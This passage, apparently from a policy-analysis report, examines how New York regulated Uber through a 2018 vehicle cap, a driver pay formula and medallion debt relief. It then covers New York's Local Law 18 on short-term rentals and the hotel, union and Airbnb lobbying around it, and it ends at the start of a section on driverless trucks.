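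The Swedish case suggests that restrictions on Uber don't always require strong taxi companies. Taxi companies played a smaller part in the dispute there than in Germany, and the restrictions depended heavily on a tax agency and unions that had their own reasons for supporting them. In China, drivers had little electoral power but won protection because they could stop traffic.

The speed of the opposition to Uber seems to have mattered as much as its strength. German and Spanish courts stopped UberPop within months, before it had many users to defend it, while American cities often banned Uber but didn't enforce the bans as the number of riders grew. But Germany and Spain also had stricter licensing and, at least in the big cities, good public transport, and a handful of countries is too few to show which difference was decisive.

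The comparison also casts doubt on how American studies measure incumbents' power. Paik and colleagues used taxi company revenue, and Wen and colleagues counted lobbyists and protests. Neither measure would show whether taxi companies could get a court to shut down a competitor, the ability that set the German and Spanish companies apart.

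## New York's limit on ride-hailing cars and help for medallion owners

In July 2015, New York Mayor Bill de Blasio backed a bill to slow the growth of ride-hailing fleets, but he dropped it within weeks. In August 2018, the City Council passed a stricter limit with his support.

### The cap that failed in 2015

The 2015 bill would have let the large ride-hailing companies add about 1% more cars over a year while the city studied traffic. New York had about 12,600 ride-hailing vehicles, so the bill would have allowed roughly 130 new ones. Medallion owners stood to gain most, and Uber reminded voters that taxi interests had donated generously to de Blasio's 2013 campaign.

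Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed riders the long waits it said the cap would cause. It also argued in advertisements that the cap would hurt black and Latino neighbourhoods that yellow cabs rarely served. Governor Andrew Cuomo sided with the company. On 22 July the mayor dropped the bill in exchange for trip data and a four-month traffic study.

That study, published in January 2016, found that ride-hailing was not the main cause of slower traffic in central Manhattan, partly because many of its trips replaced yellow-cab rides. The city had publicly justified a cap as a way to reduce congestion, so taxi owners had few arguments left beyond their own losses.

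### What had changed by 2018

Seidl (2022), in *The politics of platform capitalism*, explains the regulation of Uber in New York by the coalitions each side could build and the stories that held them together. He used discourse network analysis, which records who makes which arguments in public and finds clusters of allies who make the same ones. The method is good at identifying allies, but it can't show whether a broader coalition changed council members' votes, or whether groups joined because they could already see that Uber was losing. Several other things also changed in the three years between the votes, and a comparison of two votes in one city can't cleanly separate the possible causes.

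The growth in cars is the best documented change. The Express Tribune, citing the Taxi and Limousine Commission, reports about 80,000 ride-hailing vehicles in 2018, more than six times the 2015 figure, compared with about 14,000 yellow cabs. Some of the ride-hailing vehicles were existing livery and black cars that had joined the apps, so the total number of for-hire vehicles rose by less, from about 63,000 to just over 100,000. This growth made a cap look more urgent, but it also gave Uber more riders and drivers to call on for support, so the number of cars can't be the whole explanation.

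The congestion argument for a limit had also grown stronger. Taxi drivers protested outside the commission with signs claiming that 42% of ride-hailing cars were "empty at all times", according to Dyson (2018). The number matches research for the commission, which found that app drivers had a passenger for 58% of their working time. Drivers were parked for some of the other 42%, so the signs overstated how many empty cars were on the move. Still, the research gave the city a measure of waste that it had lacked in 2015.

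The same signs referred to six taxi drivers who had died by suicide since December. Khalifeh (2026), in *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty*, puts the total for 2018 at eight or more. Union groups blamed financial pressure from competition with the apps. Nobody can establish that for each death, but the deaths changed what the dispute was about. In a statement reported by TravelPulse's *NYC Places Cap on Ride-Hailing Vehicles*, de Blasio said the crisis was driving "working New Yorkers into poverty and our streets into gridlock". In Yandle's terms, taxi owners now had Baptists, allies who backed regulation on moral grounds. Medallion debt explains less about the council's 2018 package, which did nothing to reduce that debt.

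The content of that package fits pressure from drivers better than pressure from medallion owners, since a council that was only protecting medallion owners would have had little reason to regulate app drivers' pay. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a union that began with yellow-cab drivers, had also been signing up Uber and Lyft drivers. The Independent Drivers Guild, an association of app drivers that Uber had helped to set up in 2016, backed a cap too. If 100 cars share 1,000 trips a day, each gets ten, and another 25 cars cut that to eight. Uber gains from the extra cars because riders wait less, but the drivers already on the road lose income. By 2018, therefore, tens of thousands of Uber's drivers had become incumbents who would gain from a limit on entry. The Alliance's director, Bhairavi Desai, later said that drivers "won the vehicle cap in 2018", though a union has reason to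 claim the credit.

Uber's reputation had also suffered. In 2017 it faced a boycott campaign, allegations of sexual harassment and the revelation that it had used software to evade city inspectors. Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive that year. The scandals probably made it easier to vote against the company, but the evidence is weak because they were national and state legislatures kept passing laws that Uber liked.

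Mayor de Blasio's electoral situation is another possible explanation. In 2015 he faced re-election in two years. By 2018 he had won his second term and couldn't run for a third in a row. His change of position fits Paik and colleagues' finding on long-serving mayors. But the council had to pass the law, and most of its members still had elections ahead.

### A limit on cars and a floor under pay

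The 2018 laws paused new licences for ride-hailing vehicles for 12 months, except for wheelchair-accessible cars, and gave the commission power to regulate the number of these vehicles after that. They also required it to set minimum pay for app drivers. Shortly before the vote, Uber, Lyft and a smaller company, Via, offered a $100 million fund for struggling medallion owners if the council dropped the cap, but the council refused.

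The cap came late for medallion owners. It fixed the number of competitors near its peak, whereas the 2015 bill would have held it close to 12,600. The cap mostly protected people who already had a licensed car, most of whom drove for the apps.

The pay rule took effect in February 2019. For a trip of m miles and t minutes, a driver without a wheelchair-accessible car had to receive at least

(0.631m + 0.287t) / U

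dollars, where U is the share of drivers' working time spent with a passenger. The commission set U at 0.58. A trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes therefore paid at least $23.00. Dividing by U makes the fare cover the minutes a driver spends waiting for the next one. If U had been 0.50, the same trip would have paid $26.69.

The formula gave Uber and Lyft a reason to keep U high. If they let too many drivers log on at once, waiting time rises and the commission can raise the minimum for every trip. Like a cap, this discourages Uber and Lyft from putting too many cars on the road. But the companies began getting around the formula by locking drivers out of the apps at quiet times, so that their waiting didn't count. Some drivers reported losing nearly half their income, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026). In June 2025 the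 commission voted to restrict lockouts and raised minimum pay by 5%, to $29.07 for the standard trip, about 26% more than in 2019 (amNewYork, 2025).

California also shifted from regulating licences to regulating pay, through employment law. AB 5, passed in 2019, presumed that workers were employees unless a company could show that they were free of its control, did work outside its usual business and ran an independent trade. Uber, Lyft and the delivery companies responded with Proposition 22 and spent more than $200 million on the campaign. Uber and Lyft had lost a 2016 vote in Austin, but about 59% of California voters approved the measure in November 2020. It made app drivers independent contractors and guaranteed them 120% of the minimum wage, but only for time spent on a job, so waiting between rides stayed unpaid. New York's pay formula covers waiting time without settling whether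 drivers are employees. California's supreme court upheld Proposition 22 in 2024, and a 2025 law allowed ride-hailing drivers to unionise while remaining contractors.

### Cutting the medallion loans

The city's first programme to help with medallion debt began in 2021, three years after the cap, with $65 million. An owner could get up to $20,000 as a down payment on a renegotiated loan, plus up to $9,000 towards the first payments in cases of hardship, under the rule in the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Medallion Relief Program* (2021). By October 2021 the city had approved 57 deals that cancelled $10.4 million of debt, or about $180,000 each, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Taxi Medallion Relief Program in Full Swing* (2021).

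The Taxi Workers Alliance thought this far too little, because it did not require lenders to reduce loans to amounts drivers could repay. The union's own plan would have cut loans to at most $125,000, with the city as backstop. The city comptroller endorsed it in *Comptroller Stringer Announces Support for New York Taxi Workers Alliance Proposal*. New York Focus' *‘I Don’t See No Future’* (2024) describes how the union held protests and a hunger strike and enlisted Senator Chuck Schumer and other politicians.

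As a result, the city enlarged the programme in 2022, and Marblegate Asset Management, a large holder of medallion loans, agreed to join. Matthews (2022), in *New York City announces debt relief plan for struggling taxi drivers*, reported that it would cover 3,000 drivers who owed $550,000 on average. On a loan of that size, the lender wrote off $350,000, the city paid $30,000, and the driver repaid the remaining $170,000 over 25 years at 7.3%, or $1,234 a month. Some owners had been paying as much as $5,000 a month. The city also guaranteed the new loans, so drivers no longer risked losing their homes if they defaulted.

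The deal also benefited lenders, although they bore most of its nominal cost. Medallions were selling for about $100,000 in 2021, according to Gothamist, so a lender that foreclosed could expect about half of the $200,000 it would receive under the deal in cash and guaranteed debt. Much of the city's subsidy was therefore the guarantee, which protected lenders against the drop in medallion prices.

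By February 2025 the two programmes had cut the debts of 2,034 owners by about $471 million, an average of about $230,000 each, according to the commission chair's testimony to the council, summarised in citymeetings.nyc's *Overview and impact of the taxi medallion owner relief program* (2025). The city had spent $65.7 million on grants and set aside about $50 million to cover defaults. Of the 2,367 medallions covered, 419 (nearly 18%) were in default, and only 45 of those had buyers. The guarantee may therefore cost the city much more in future.

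Lenders could refuse to take part, and some did. The programme closed to new applicants in April 2024 with hundreds of owners still in debt. In May 2025 Desai asked the city to reopen it for about 200 remaining loans (citymeetings.nyc, *Testimony by Bhairavi Desai, Executive Director of New York Taxi Workers Alliance*, 2025).

### Paying licence owners in Victoria

The Australian state of Victoria passed a law in 2017 that removed the limit on taxi numbers and paid taxi owners A$100,000 for their first licence and A$50,000 for each of up to three more. From July 2018 the state recovered the money through a levy of A$1 on every taxi and ride-hailing trip.

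| | New York, 2021–2024 | Victoria, from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Who received help | Owners of a few medallions who had loans | Licence owners, with or without loans |
| Who paid | Lenders and city taxpayers | Riders, through the levy |
| Limit on competitors | Kept the cap on ride-hailing cars | Ended the limit on taxis |

Victoria's payments favoured small owners, and someone with four licences received an average of A$62,500 for each. This was far below the peak price of a Melbourne licence, around A$500,000. Thousands of taxi and hire-car owners and drivers from Victoria and other states still joined a class action against Uber, which agreed in 2024 to pay them about A$272 million.

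### Should governments compensate the owners?

Wyman argues that governments generally should not compensate medallion owners. They don't normally repay investors who lose money to a new technology, and Wyman sees the legalisation of Uber as mostly a response to new technology. If investors expected taxpayers to cover such losses, they would put too much money into risky assets.

This argument holds only if the loss was at least roughly foreseeable. New York had been adding medallions since 1996 and had licensed green cabs. Two-way radios had changed the trade after the Second World War. In 1998 a business professor told the *New York Times Magazine* that people would soon summon a non-medallion cab by pressing a couple of buttons on a phone.

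Wyman also objects that compensation would make the public pay for a bad policy twice, first through years of high fares and poor service and again when the policy ended. Other industries would see that the government buys back monopolies and would have more reason to lobby for their own.

Owners reply that they relied on the city's rules and that the city raised nearly $1 billion by selling medallions. Wyman isn't persuaded, because nobody can reasonably expect a law never to change, and New York made bidders acknowledge in writing that medallion values and regulations could change. An exception would be if an agency deliberately misled buyers about prices, as some owners and lenders alleged in court. In 2020 New York's attorney general made a similar accusation and demanded $810 million from the city.

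Wyman thinks fairness is a stronger argument for helping drivers who had spent years saving for a single medallion. Unlike fleets or the two oncologists among the plaintiffs in one New York lawsuit, these drivers had no practical way to spread their risk and may not have understood it. Wyman estimates that about 4,500 New York owners might qualify. But the city would have to decide who counts as unsophisticated, and the money might come from taxpayers poorer than the owners. If governments do pay, Wyman thinks they should pay cash, because restricting the apps instead would leave passengers with higher fares or worse service for years.

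New York followed only part of this advice. It gave financial relief only to owners with no more than five or six medallions, depending on the programme. But it also kept the cap, which Wyman would object to if the purpose was to protect medallion owners. The council also intended the cap to reduce traffic and raise app drivers' incomes, and Wyman's objection is weaker against those aims.

David Suska, another legal scholar, argues for compensating incumbents because those who expect payment have less reason to fight reform. Wyman answers that many American governments had already legalised ride-hailing without paying anyone, so little resistance remained, though Suska's argument might be stronger in Europe. A duty to pay could also delay reform, because officials would have to find the money first. Massachusetts lawmakers considered buying back medallions when they legalised Uber and Lyft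 in 2016 but decided it would cost too much. They instead adopted a temporary surcharge of 20 cents a ride, with 5 cents of it to help taxi firms adapt.

The evidence for Suska's argument is mixed. Ireland opened its taxi market in the early 2000s, and a court ruled that the state owed licence owners nothing. Under political pressure, the government paid some of them anyway, yet it restored limits on licences after the 2008 financial crisis. In New York, the $100 million offer failed in 2018 even though medallion owners were desperate, probably partly because most drivers who wanted a cap didn't own medallions and would have got nothing from the fund. Paying licence owners can settle a dispute over licences, but by then the dispute was also about all drivers' earnings.

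### The cap and the pay rule in 2026

The pause on new licences was meant to last 12 months but has now lasted more than eight years. In 2023 the city tried to allow unlimited licences for electric cars, but a judge blocked the plan after the Taxi Workers Alliance objected (Streetsblog NYC, *Judge Blocks City From Its Plan to Issue Unlimited EV Uber Lyft*, 2023). In February 2026 the commission again decided not to release more licences, except for wheelchair-accessible cars. New York had 103,618 for-hire vehicles, 14% fewer than in August 2019. Trips still grew 4.6% in the year to December 2025, and riders waited an average of 5.4 minutes for an Uber or Lyft. The cap doesn't seem to have harmed service much, although the commission's review includes no estimate of how fares or waits would have changed without it.

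Uber and the taxis have also become partners. Uber now passes some ride requests to yellow cabs through taxi apps, and it forwarded more than 800,000 from Manhattan alone in one recent month. The city's congestion charge, which began in January 2025, adds 75 cents to a taxi trip in central Manhattan and $1.50 to an Uber or Lyft trip. Taxi trips in the charging zone rose 17% in the first nine months of that year, while Uber and Lyft trips fell 4.5%.

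The commission has raised minimum pay repeatedly, most recently by 3.36% in March 2026 to match inflation. Its November report, which Khalifeh describes, found that yellow-cab drivers took home $40,000 to $58,000 a year before tax and app drivers $43,000 to $54,000. These similar incomes help explain why one union can represent both groups. But most yellow-cab drivers lease their cars, so debt relief did not directly help them, and their weekly lease payments have risen 32% since 2022.

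Job security has become the next issue. In June 2026 Lyft joined Uber in suing to block a city law on driver retention, which the companies said would force them to keep dangerous drivers (BNN Bloomberg, *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law*, 2026). In November Mayor Zohran Mamdani nominated three worker advocates to the commission's board, subject to the council's approval. One had helped delivery workers win a minimum pay rate, and another is a taxi driver's daughter (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Nominates Three Worker Advocates to Fight for Taxi Drivers*, 2026). Desai, whose union now represents more than 28,000 taxi and ride-hailing drivers, urged the council to confirm them quickly.

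## Hotels, housing groups and short-term rentals

Taxi owners in New York waited seven years after Uber's arrival for a lasting limit on its cars. The law favored hotels much sooner. In 2010, when Airbnb was three years old, New York State banned renting out most apartments for less than 30 days unless the host stayed there too. But hosts widely defied the ban, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *What Happens at Hotels When Laws Restrict Airbnbs?*, and effective enforcement began only in September 2023, 13 years later.

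Airbnb could not use Uber's strategy of asking state legislatures to override hostile cities, because here the state itself had written the ban. Uber also had riders who voted in the cities where they rode, while most of Airbnb's guests lived and voted elsewhere. Airbnb's hosts were local, but renters worried about their rent far outnumbered them.

### The hotel association's 2016 plan

The American Hotel and Lodging Association, the hotel industry's main lobbying group, began its first large national campaign against short-term rentals in 2016. Axios' *The hotel industry has a multi-million dollar plan to stop Airbnb* summarises internal association documents that the New York Times obtained. The annual budget was $5.6 million, less than Uber and Lyft spent on the Austin vote alone that year.

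The association paid for a Pennsylvania State University professor's work on illegal Airbnb listings and published reports on individual cities. It built ties with hotel unions, affordable-housing groups, neighbourhood associations and politicians, and planned a campaign of testimonials from people harmed by short-term rentals. It also helped launch AirbnbWATCH, a group founded by the Democratic strategist Mike Lux. *Hotel industry takes on Airbnb in a high-stakes lobbying battle* (Pathe, 2019) confirms that Lux's organisation received hotel money and that hotels were working with unions and activists they had opposed on the minimum wage.

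The association counted as accomplishments a letter from Senators Brian Schatz, Elizabeth Warren and Dianne Feinstein asking the Federal Trade Commission to look more closely at Airbnb, and a New York law with steep fines for advertising illegal short-term rentals. The letter was not binding, and the New York law mattered more, but the association's claim to it calls for some skepticism because lobbyists have to show their members results. The law enforced a ban that was already six years old when the national campaign began, and New York's hotel workers' union had been fighting short-term rentals for most of that time.

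### How a complaint about competition became a housing question

Hotels will not win over many travellers by complaining about cheaper rooms. In October 2016 the chief executive of LaSalle Hotel Properties, which had four hotels in New York, told investors that the advertising law would help the business a great deal, "certainly in terms of the pricing". A week later the company's finance chief said the law was about "a level playing field". Airbnb wrote to LaSalle to ask which statement it stood by (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Airbnb Hits Back at Hotel CEO's Comments Over New York Home-Sharing Law*).

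Another weakness of the level-playing-field argument was that Airbnb could meet its demands. Hotels had complained that hosts paid no hotel taxes. Airbnb told Axios that when it arranged to collect them, hotels changed their position and lobbied cities to turn the money down. Airbnb had an obvious interest in this account, but the logic holds regardless of the source. An entrant can answer a complaint about unequal taxes by paying the tax, but it can answer a complaint that short-term rentals use up homes only by reducing the number of rentals.

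The housing argument is that short-term rentals take homes away from tenants when tourists are more profitable. If a landlord can let a flat to a tenant for $3,000 a month or to tourists for $200 a night, tourists bring in more once they book over 15 nights a month (before cleaning and other costs), and the city has one home fewer. Scott Stringer, then New York City's comptroller, estimated in 2018 that Airbnb accounted for 9.2% of the rise in the city's rents between 2009 and 2016, according to Epicenter NYC. Other researchers have found that short-term rentals raise rents, but only a little compared with zoning and other city policies.

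By 2018, New York politicians were debating short-term rentals mostly as a housing issue. Council member Justin Brannan promoted a bill requiring booking platforms to report monthly on their hosts, which he said would help the city find landlords who kept affordable flats empty for use as unlicensed hotels (Planetizen, 2018). Airbnb responded with a report on hotel-industry donations to council members and planned television advertisements against some of those members, according to Fortune (2018). The council's speaker, Corey Johnson, who had taken money from the hotel union, answered that illegal hotels reduced the supply of affordable housing. The council passed the bill.

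The city openly gave lost hotel jobs and hotel taxes as reasons for acting, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2023). Its other reasons included lost housing, higher rents and strangers passing through residential buildings. Housing became the most prominent reason.

### Why enforcement took 13 years

Airbnb went to court against three New York laws in a row.

| Law | What it added | What happened in court |
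|---|---|---|
| State advertising law, 2016 | Fines of up to $7,500 for advertising an illegal short-term rental | Airbnb sued, then dropped the case when the city agreed to fine hosts and not the company |
| City data-sharing law, 2018 | Monthly reports from platforms about their hosts | A federal judge blocked it in January 2019, and the city passed a narrower law in 2020 |
| Local Law 18, 2022 | Registration of hosts, and a ban on platforms processing unregistered bookings | The city postponed enforcement until a state judge dismissed Airbnb's suit in August 2023 |

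The 2016 settlement left the city to find hosts one at a time. Inspectors had tens of thousands of listings to check and no list of addresses. *Special Interests vs. the Public Interest* (Salinger, Latham and colleagues, 2024), a study for Airbnb, estimated that the average New York listing earned $7,900 a year after expenses and taxes. A host earning that much would still come out ahead unless the city imposed the maximum fine about once a year.

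This is why the data-sharing law mattered, and why Airbnb benefited from blocking it for about two years. The judge found that demanding so much information about every host probably breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Evidence from Chicago suggests that the delay weakened enforcement. *The Effects of Short-Term Rental Regulation* (Jin, Wagman and Zhong, 2024) compared Chicago with three other cities and found that its Airbnb listings fell 16.4% in the two years after a new ordinance. The fall became statistically significant only after platforms began sending the city detailed data.

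Local Law 18 solved the problem differently, by requiring hosts to register and barring platforms from taking payment for unregistered listings. The city no longer has to catch unregistered hosts, because Airbnb cannot process their bookings. The law was introduced in May 2021, enacted on 9 January 2022 and enforced from 5 September 2023 (Trowbridge, 2026, *Market Reaction to Short-Term Rental Regulation*).

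The last lawsuit delayed enforcement by only about two months. Homeowners objected too. The Real Deal's *Airbnbust rocks New York's short-term rental landscape* describes a group of 350 owners of one- and two-family houses, most of whom said they depended on short-term rental income. That is a respectable size for a local association, but tiny compared with the thousands of emails that Uber's riders sent to a single city council in a day.

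### Hotel owners and hotel workers

New York's hotel lobby consists of two organisations that sometimes fight each other. The Hotel Association of New York City represents owners, and the Hotel and Gaming Trades Council is a union of about 40,000 workers.

The hotel owners' association and the hotel workers' union, the Hotel and Gaming Trades Council, both wanted Local Law 18 and both claim credit for it. The association says the law passed because of its lobbyists and a "coordinated push with an affordable housing coalition", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How NYC hotels use regulations to block Airbnb competition*. The union's *Airbnb-backed bills fail in City Council* (2025) credits years of advocacy by tenants, community activists and hotel workers, and doesn't mention owners.

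In October 2024 the two sides split over a bill to license hotels. According to the New York City Council, the bill requires operators to hold a two-year licence, staff the front desk around the clock and give workers panic buttons. Hotels with 100 rooms or more must also employ most of their workers directly, so they cannot contract out housekeeping. The union backed the bill, and Epicenter NYC describes the union's campaign to constrain hotel owners as a war. The council passed the bill after its sponsor, Julie Menin, had signed up 40 of the 51 members.

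The split helps show who had influence, because a council that simply served hotel owners would probably not have passed the licensing law. The union has members who vote in the city, attend hearings and can describe what losing a job would mean. It also gains from rules that owners don't want. City Journal, published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, blames the union's influence for a rule requiring special permission for each new hotel, and says that nobody applied to build one in the rule's first year.

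That rule stops new hotels from sharing what existing owners gain from the ban on Airbnb, which gives those owners more reason to defend the ban, even if they dislike the union that helped to secure it.

### What Local Law 18 did to listings, rents and hotel prices

Short-term listings in New York City fell from almost 13,000 to about 1,600, according to *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?* (2026), a post on the blog datastream that names no funder. Airbnb puts the fall at more than 90% and the union at 92%. The three sources count slightly different things but agree on the scale. Hosts have since registered slowly. Registrations had passed 3,500 by September 2026, according to City Limits' *Short-Term Rental Registrations Surpass 3,500 for First Time Since City Overhaul*.

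Fewer of those homes went back to ordinary tenants than the drop suggests. datastream found that by January 2024, 44% of the banned listings had left Airbnb, 42% had switched to stays of at least 30 nights, 7% offered a private room instead, and 7% were still operating as short-term rentals. Some that left Airbnb presumably became ordinary rentals, but owners might have sold others, kept them empty or moved relatives in. Together, the banned listings equalled about five months of the city's normal homebuilding.

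datastream estimated the effect on rents by comparing neighbourhoods with many short-term rentals to neighbourhoods in the same borough with few, before and after enforcement, allowing for new construction. Its best estimate is that the law saved a typical renter $52 a year, with a confidence interval from an extra cost of $71 to a saving of $175. Even $175 is about 0.4% of a year's rent at the citywide average of $3,730 a month that Airbnb cites.

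Comparing rents between neighbourhoods could understate the law's benefit. If flats return to the market in Midtown, some people who would have rented in Brooklyn may move to Midtown instead, easing rents in both places. The comparison would miss the shared part of that gain. But short-term rentals were only 0.59% of the city's rental stock before the ban, so a large citywide effect is unlikely. Critics of the law often point out that rents have risen about 11% since 2023. That increase alone does not show whether the law lowered rents, because they might have risen 11.2% without it.

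Hotels gained more clearly. UCLA researchers Yiyang Zeng and Mariko Sakakibara studied earlier laws by comparing hotels in New York City with those across the river in New Jersey, which didn't adopt similar restrictions until 2020. Using data from 2013 to 2019, they found that restrictions raised hotel revenue by an average of 3.5%, and by 6.2% at hotels with fewer than 75 rooms that raised their prices more than usual. Zervas and colleagues had found that Airbnb hurt small and cheap hotels most in Texas, so it makes sense that these hotels recovered most.

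The main estimate for Local Law 18 comes from a paper by Sebastian Anastasi and colleagues in the *European Journal of Political Economy*. Boing Boing's *NYC hotels pocket billions after helping push through Airbnb ban* (2025) reports that the paper found hotel prices rose by up to $19 a night and hotels earned $2.9 billion in extra revenue over 18 months. An increase is believable, but its size is uncertain because these figures are hard to reconcile. New York had between 121,500 and 135,000 hotel rooms in those years. With 130,000 rooms and 84% occupancy, hotels would have sold about 60 million room-nights over 548 nights. An extra $19 on each would bring in about $1.1 billion, while $2.9 billion would require about $48 a night. An earlier version of the paper put the price rise at 14.4%, which is also well above $19 on a typical New York room.

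Other factors pushed up hotel prices at the same time. The city was renting hotel rooms to shelter asylum seekers and homeless people (Reason, 2025), which left fewer for tourists. Occupancy averaged 84.1% in the year to March 2026, and fewer than 6,600 rooms were under construction.

Salinger and colleagues, whom Airbnb paid, estimated first-year losses from Local Law 18 at $197 million for hosts, about $640 million for shops, restaurants and other businesses that serve visitors, and $82 million in tax. For Boston, New Orleans and Philadelphia, they built a comparison from similar cities with lighter rules. For New York, they used only the change from the year before, so the estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed in the city that year. They also left out any benefit to renters or neighbours. Part of the business spending moved a few miles away, since datastream found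 that Airbnb activity in Jersey City and Newark rose 241% after the ban.

The hosts who lost most were not the investors the housing campaign had described. The densest cluster of short-term rentals was in Cambria Heights, in southeast Queens near Kennedy airport, in an area where 63% of homes are owner-occupied. According to datastream, a lost listing cost about two months of local median income in the richest fifth of postcodes and almost six months in the poorest fifth.

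### Were the housing groups Baptists?

New York's hotels and housing groups fit Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists well. Unusually, the hotels, which were the bootleggers in this case, described the alliance in writing. The hotel association's plan included building ties with housing groups, and New York's hotel owners boasted of a coordinated push with one.

The account also implies that bootleggers care most about the details of the rules. The city's rules generally require the host to be present, allow no more than two guests (not counting small children) and require that guests have access to the whole home. The first requirement stops a family from renting out its own house while on holiday, which isn't necessary to keep flats for tenants, because nobody else would have lived there that week. The guest limit and the ban on locked doors also return very few flats to tenants,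 but they make a short-term rental a poor substitute for a hotel room, especially for families.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. Inspectors can check a strict rule, but once owners may rent out an empty house during a holiday, the city has to work out whether they really live there. The restrictions also follow from older building and housing rules. Farah Louis, the council member who tried to relax the restrictions, blamed conflicts with those older rules when she cut back her bill. Sceptics blamed hotel lobbying, as reported in The Real Deal's *Airbnb's push for a revival gutted by changes in legislation*, though both explanations could be right.

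The strongest challenge to this account is that housing politics might have produced a ban without hotels' involvement. In June 2024 Barcelona's mayor, Jaume Collboni, announced that the city would not renew any of its roughly 10,000 tourist-flat licences when they expire in November 2028. The plan goes further than New York's law in one respect, because it would close flats that are licensed, inspected and legal. The city justifies it on housing grounds, with some support from research. García-López and colleagues found that Barcelona neighbourhoods with more Airbnb listings had higher rents and house prices, as summarised in *Enhancing Regional Airbnb Trend Forecasting Using LLM-Based Embeddings* (2025).

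Barcelona's hotels gain from the plan but do not seem to have led the movement behind it. The city had already frozen new hotel licences in 2015 and restricted them from 2017, also to control tourism. A council acting for hotel owners would probably not have done that, although existing hotels do benefit when a city keeps out new ones. Barcelona's case suggests that a city can adopt a severe rule without hotels leading the effort if its residents are angry enough.

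Barcelona's plan doesn't show that New York could have restricted short-term rentals without the hotel industry's support. Barcelona could let licences lapse, while New York had to find unlicensed hosts. The Catalan decree behind the plan also gave owners five years' notice, which works as a kind of compensation. The plan has only been announced so far, and Barcelona has a municipal election in May 2027. If the plan survives the election and the city enforces it, the case that housing politics alone can bring about such restrictions will be much stronger.

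In New York, hotels probably added persistence. Tenants' groups have many other issues to work on, and an unenforced ban is easy to forget. The hotel union and the owners' association had a reason to keep working on the same rule for more than a decade, through lawsuits and failed attempts, until the city had a version that worked. Yandle expected Baptists to monitor enforcement while bootleggers stayed in the background, but in New York the groups with money at stake did much of the monitoring.

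### Airbnb's $10 million

Airbnb could usually outspend its opponents. In 2019 it raised more than $4 million to overturn Jersey City's restrictions in a referendum, but lost heavily to a coalition that spent about a quarter as much. Economists who study Local Law 18 attribute the hotels' success to their small numbers, since New York had 1,339 hotels and roughly 22,000 Airbnb listings. That explains why hosts didn't organise themselves, but it leaves out Airbnb, a single company that could organise on their behalf, as Uber had done for its riders.

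In February 2025 Airbnb put $5 million into a super PAC, a committee that can spend without limit on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. City & State's *Airbnb to up its spending in NY races to $10 million* (2025) reported plans to double that sum. Airbnb wanted the council to let owners of one- and two-family houses take up to four guests, lock internal doors and rent out their homes while away. Louis's bill, Intro 1107, contained these changes when she introduced it in November 2024. Early amendments removed all but the door locks, but by autumn 2025 Airbnb and the union both described a bill that again let owners host while away. Council member Mercedes Narcisse sponsored a second bill, Intro 948.

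Airbnb also copied the hotels' methods. Its coalition for Intro 1107 included local branches of the civil rights organisation NAACP, the New York Urban League and all five borough chambers of commerce, according to Airbnb's *Two years later, momentum grows to reform NYC's short-term rental rules* (2025). Homeowners knocked on doors and spoke at rallies. These groups had their own reasons to join, because many Black homeowners in Queens and Brooklyn had lost income. The NAACP had also agreed in 2017 to share revenue with Airbnb. Both sides therefore had a moral argument about housing, since Airbnb's allies spoke for owners who needed help with the mortgage and the union's allies spoke for tenants.

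The election money bought very little. Much of it went to council members who were going to win anyway, as Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025) documents. Airbnb's committee paid for a billboard thanking Louis, who had no primary election that year. Politicians who would have won without the help have little reason to take risks in return. The committee backed a challenger for higher office only once, spending over $163,000 on Rafael Salamanca for Bronx borough president, and he lost by 37 points. In southeast Queens, Airbnb and the hotel workers' union supported the same winning candidate, so neither had a clear claim on him.

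Airbnb fared worse in the mayoral race. Its committee launched a $1 million advertising campaign against Zohran Mamdani and two other candidates, the Washington Examiner reported. The hotel union also backed a losing candidate in the primary, pledging $1 million to Andrew Cuomo. But in the general election, a hotel workers' committee spent $810,322 supporting Mamdani, while Airbnb's co-founder Joe Gebbia gave $3.5 million of his own money to committees supporting Cuomo, according to Citizens Union's *Super PACs in the 2025 New York City General Election* (2025). Mamdani won by 9.4 points. Airbnb had added another $5 million to its committee after the primary but spent only about 4% of it.

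Citizens Union, which campaigns for public funding of elections, presents all this as a defeat for big money. That is accurate for the elections, but the money may have helped the bills advance. They got a committee hearing on 20 November, and council members expected to vote on one of them at their last meeting of the year on 18 December. Hundreds of hotel workers and tenants rallied at City Hall, and the union ran television advertisements. The bill did not reach the final agenda (Bloomberg Law, *Airbnb's NYC Comeback Dashed After Bill Easing Restrictions Dies*, 2025). Because unfinished bills lapse when a new council takes office, Airbnb had to start again under a mayor it had campaigned against.

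In March 2026 Airbnb asked for a two-month pause in the ban during the football World Cup. Council leaders replied that this was "not a proposal that we will entertain". On 30 November, with some hotel rooms selling for over $1,000 a night, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, proposed allowing short stays in hosts' main homes where their leases permit it, with Airbnb collecting the hotel tax. *Mamdani's admin shuts down Airbnb CEO's comeback push* (Chu, 2026) reports that the Mamdani administration rejected the idea within days. City Hall said homes should be for New Yorkers and not "investment opportunities for predatory actors" (EconoTimes, *NYC Keeps Short-Term-Rental Rules as Chesky Seeks Primary-Home Rentals*, 2026). A new bill, Int. 0879-2026, has been in committee since April and covers only owner-occupied one- and two-family homes, which fit City Hall's description least.

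## Truck drivers and driverless trucks

California's ban on heavy self-driving trucks needed almost no enforcement, because the companies developing them obeyed it. An 80,000-pound truck with an empty driver's seat is hard to hide, and a company that ran one illegally would struggle to find insurers or customers. New York's hotels, by contrast, waited 13 years for effective enforcement of a ban that many hosts ignored, since a host can rent out a flat without attracting attention. Truck drivers therefore had to keep officials from letting a competitor in, while hotels and taxi owners had to get officials to act against one already in business.

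### What happens when nobody acts

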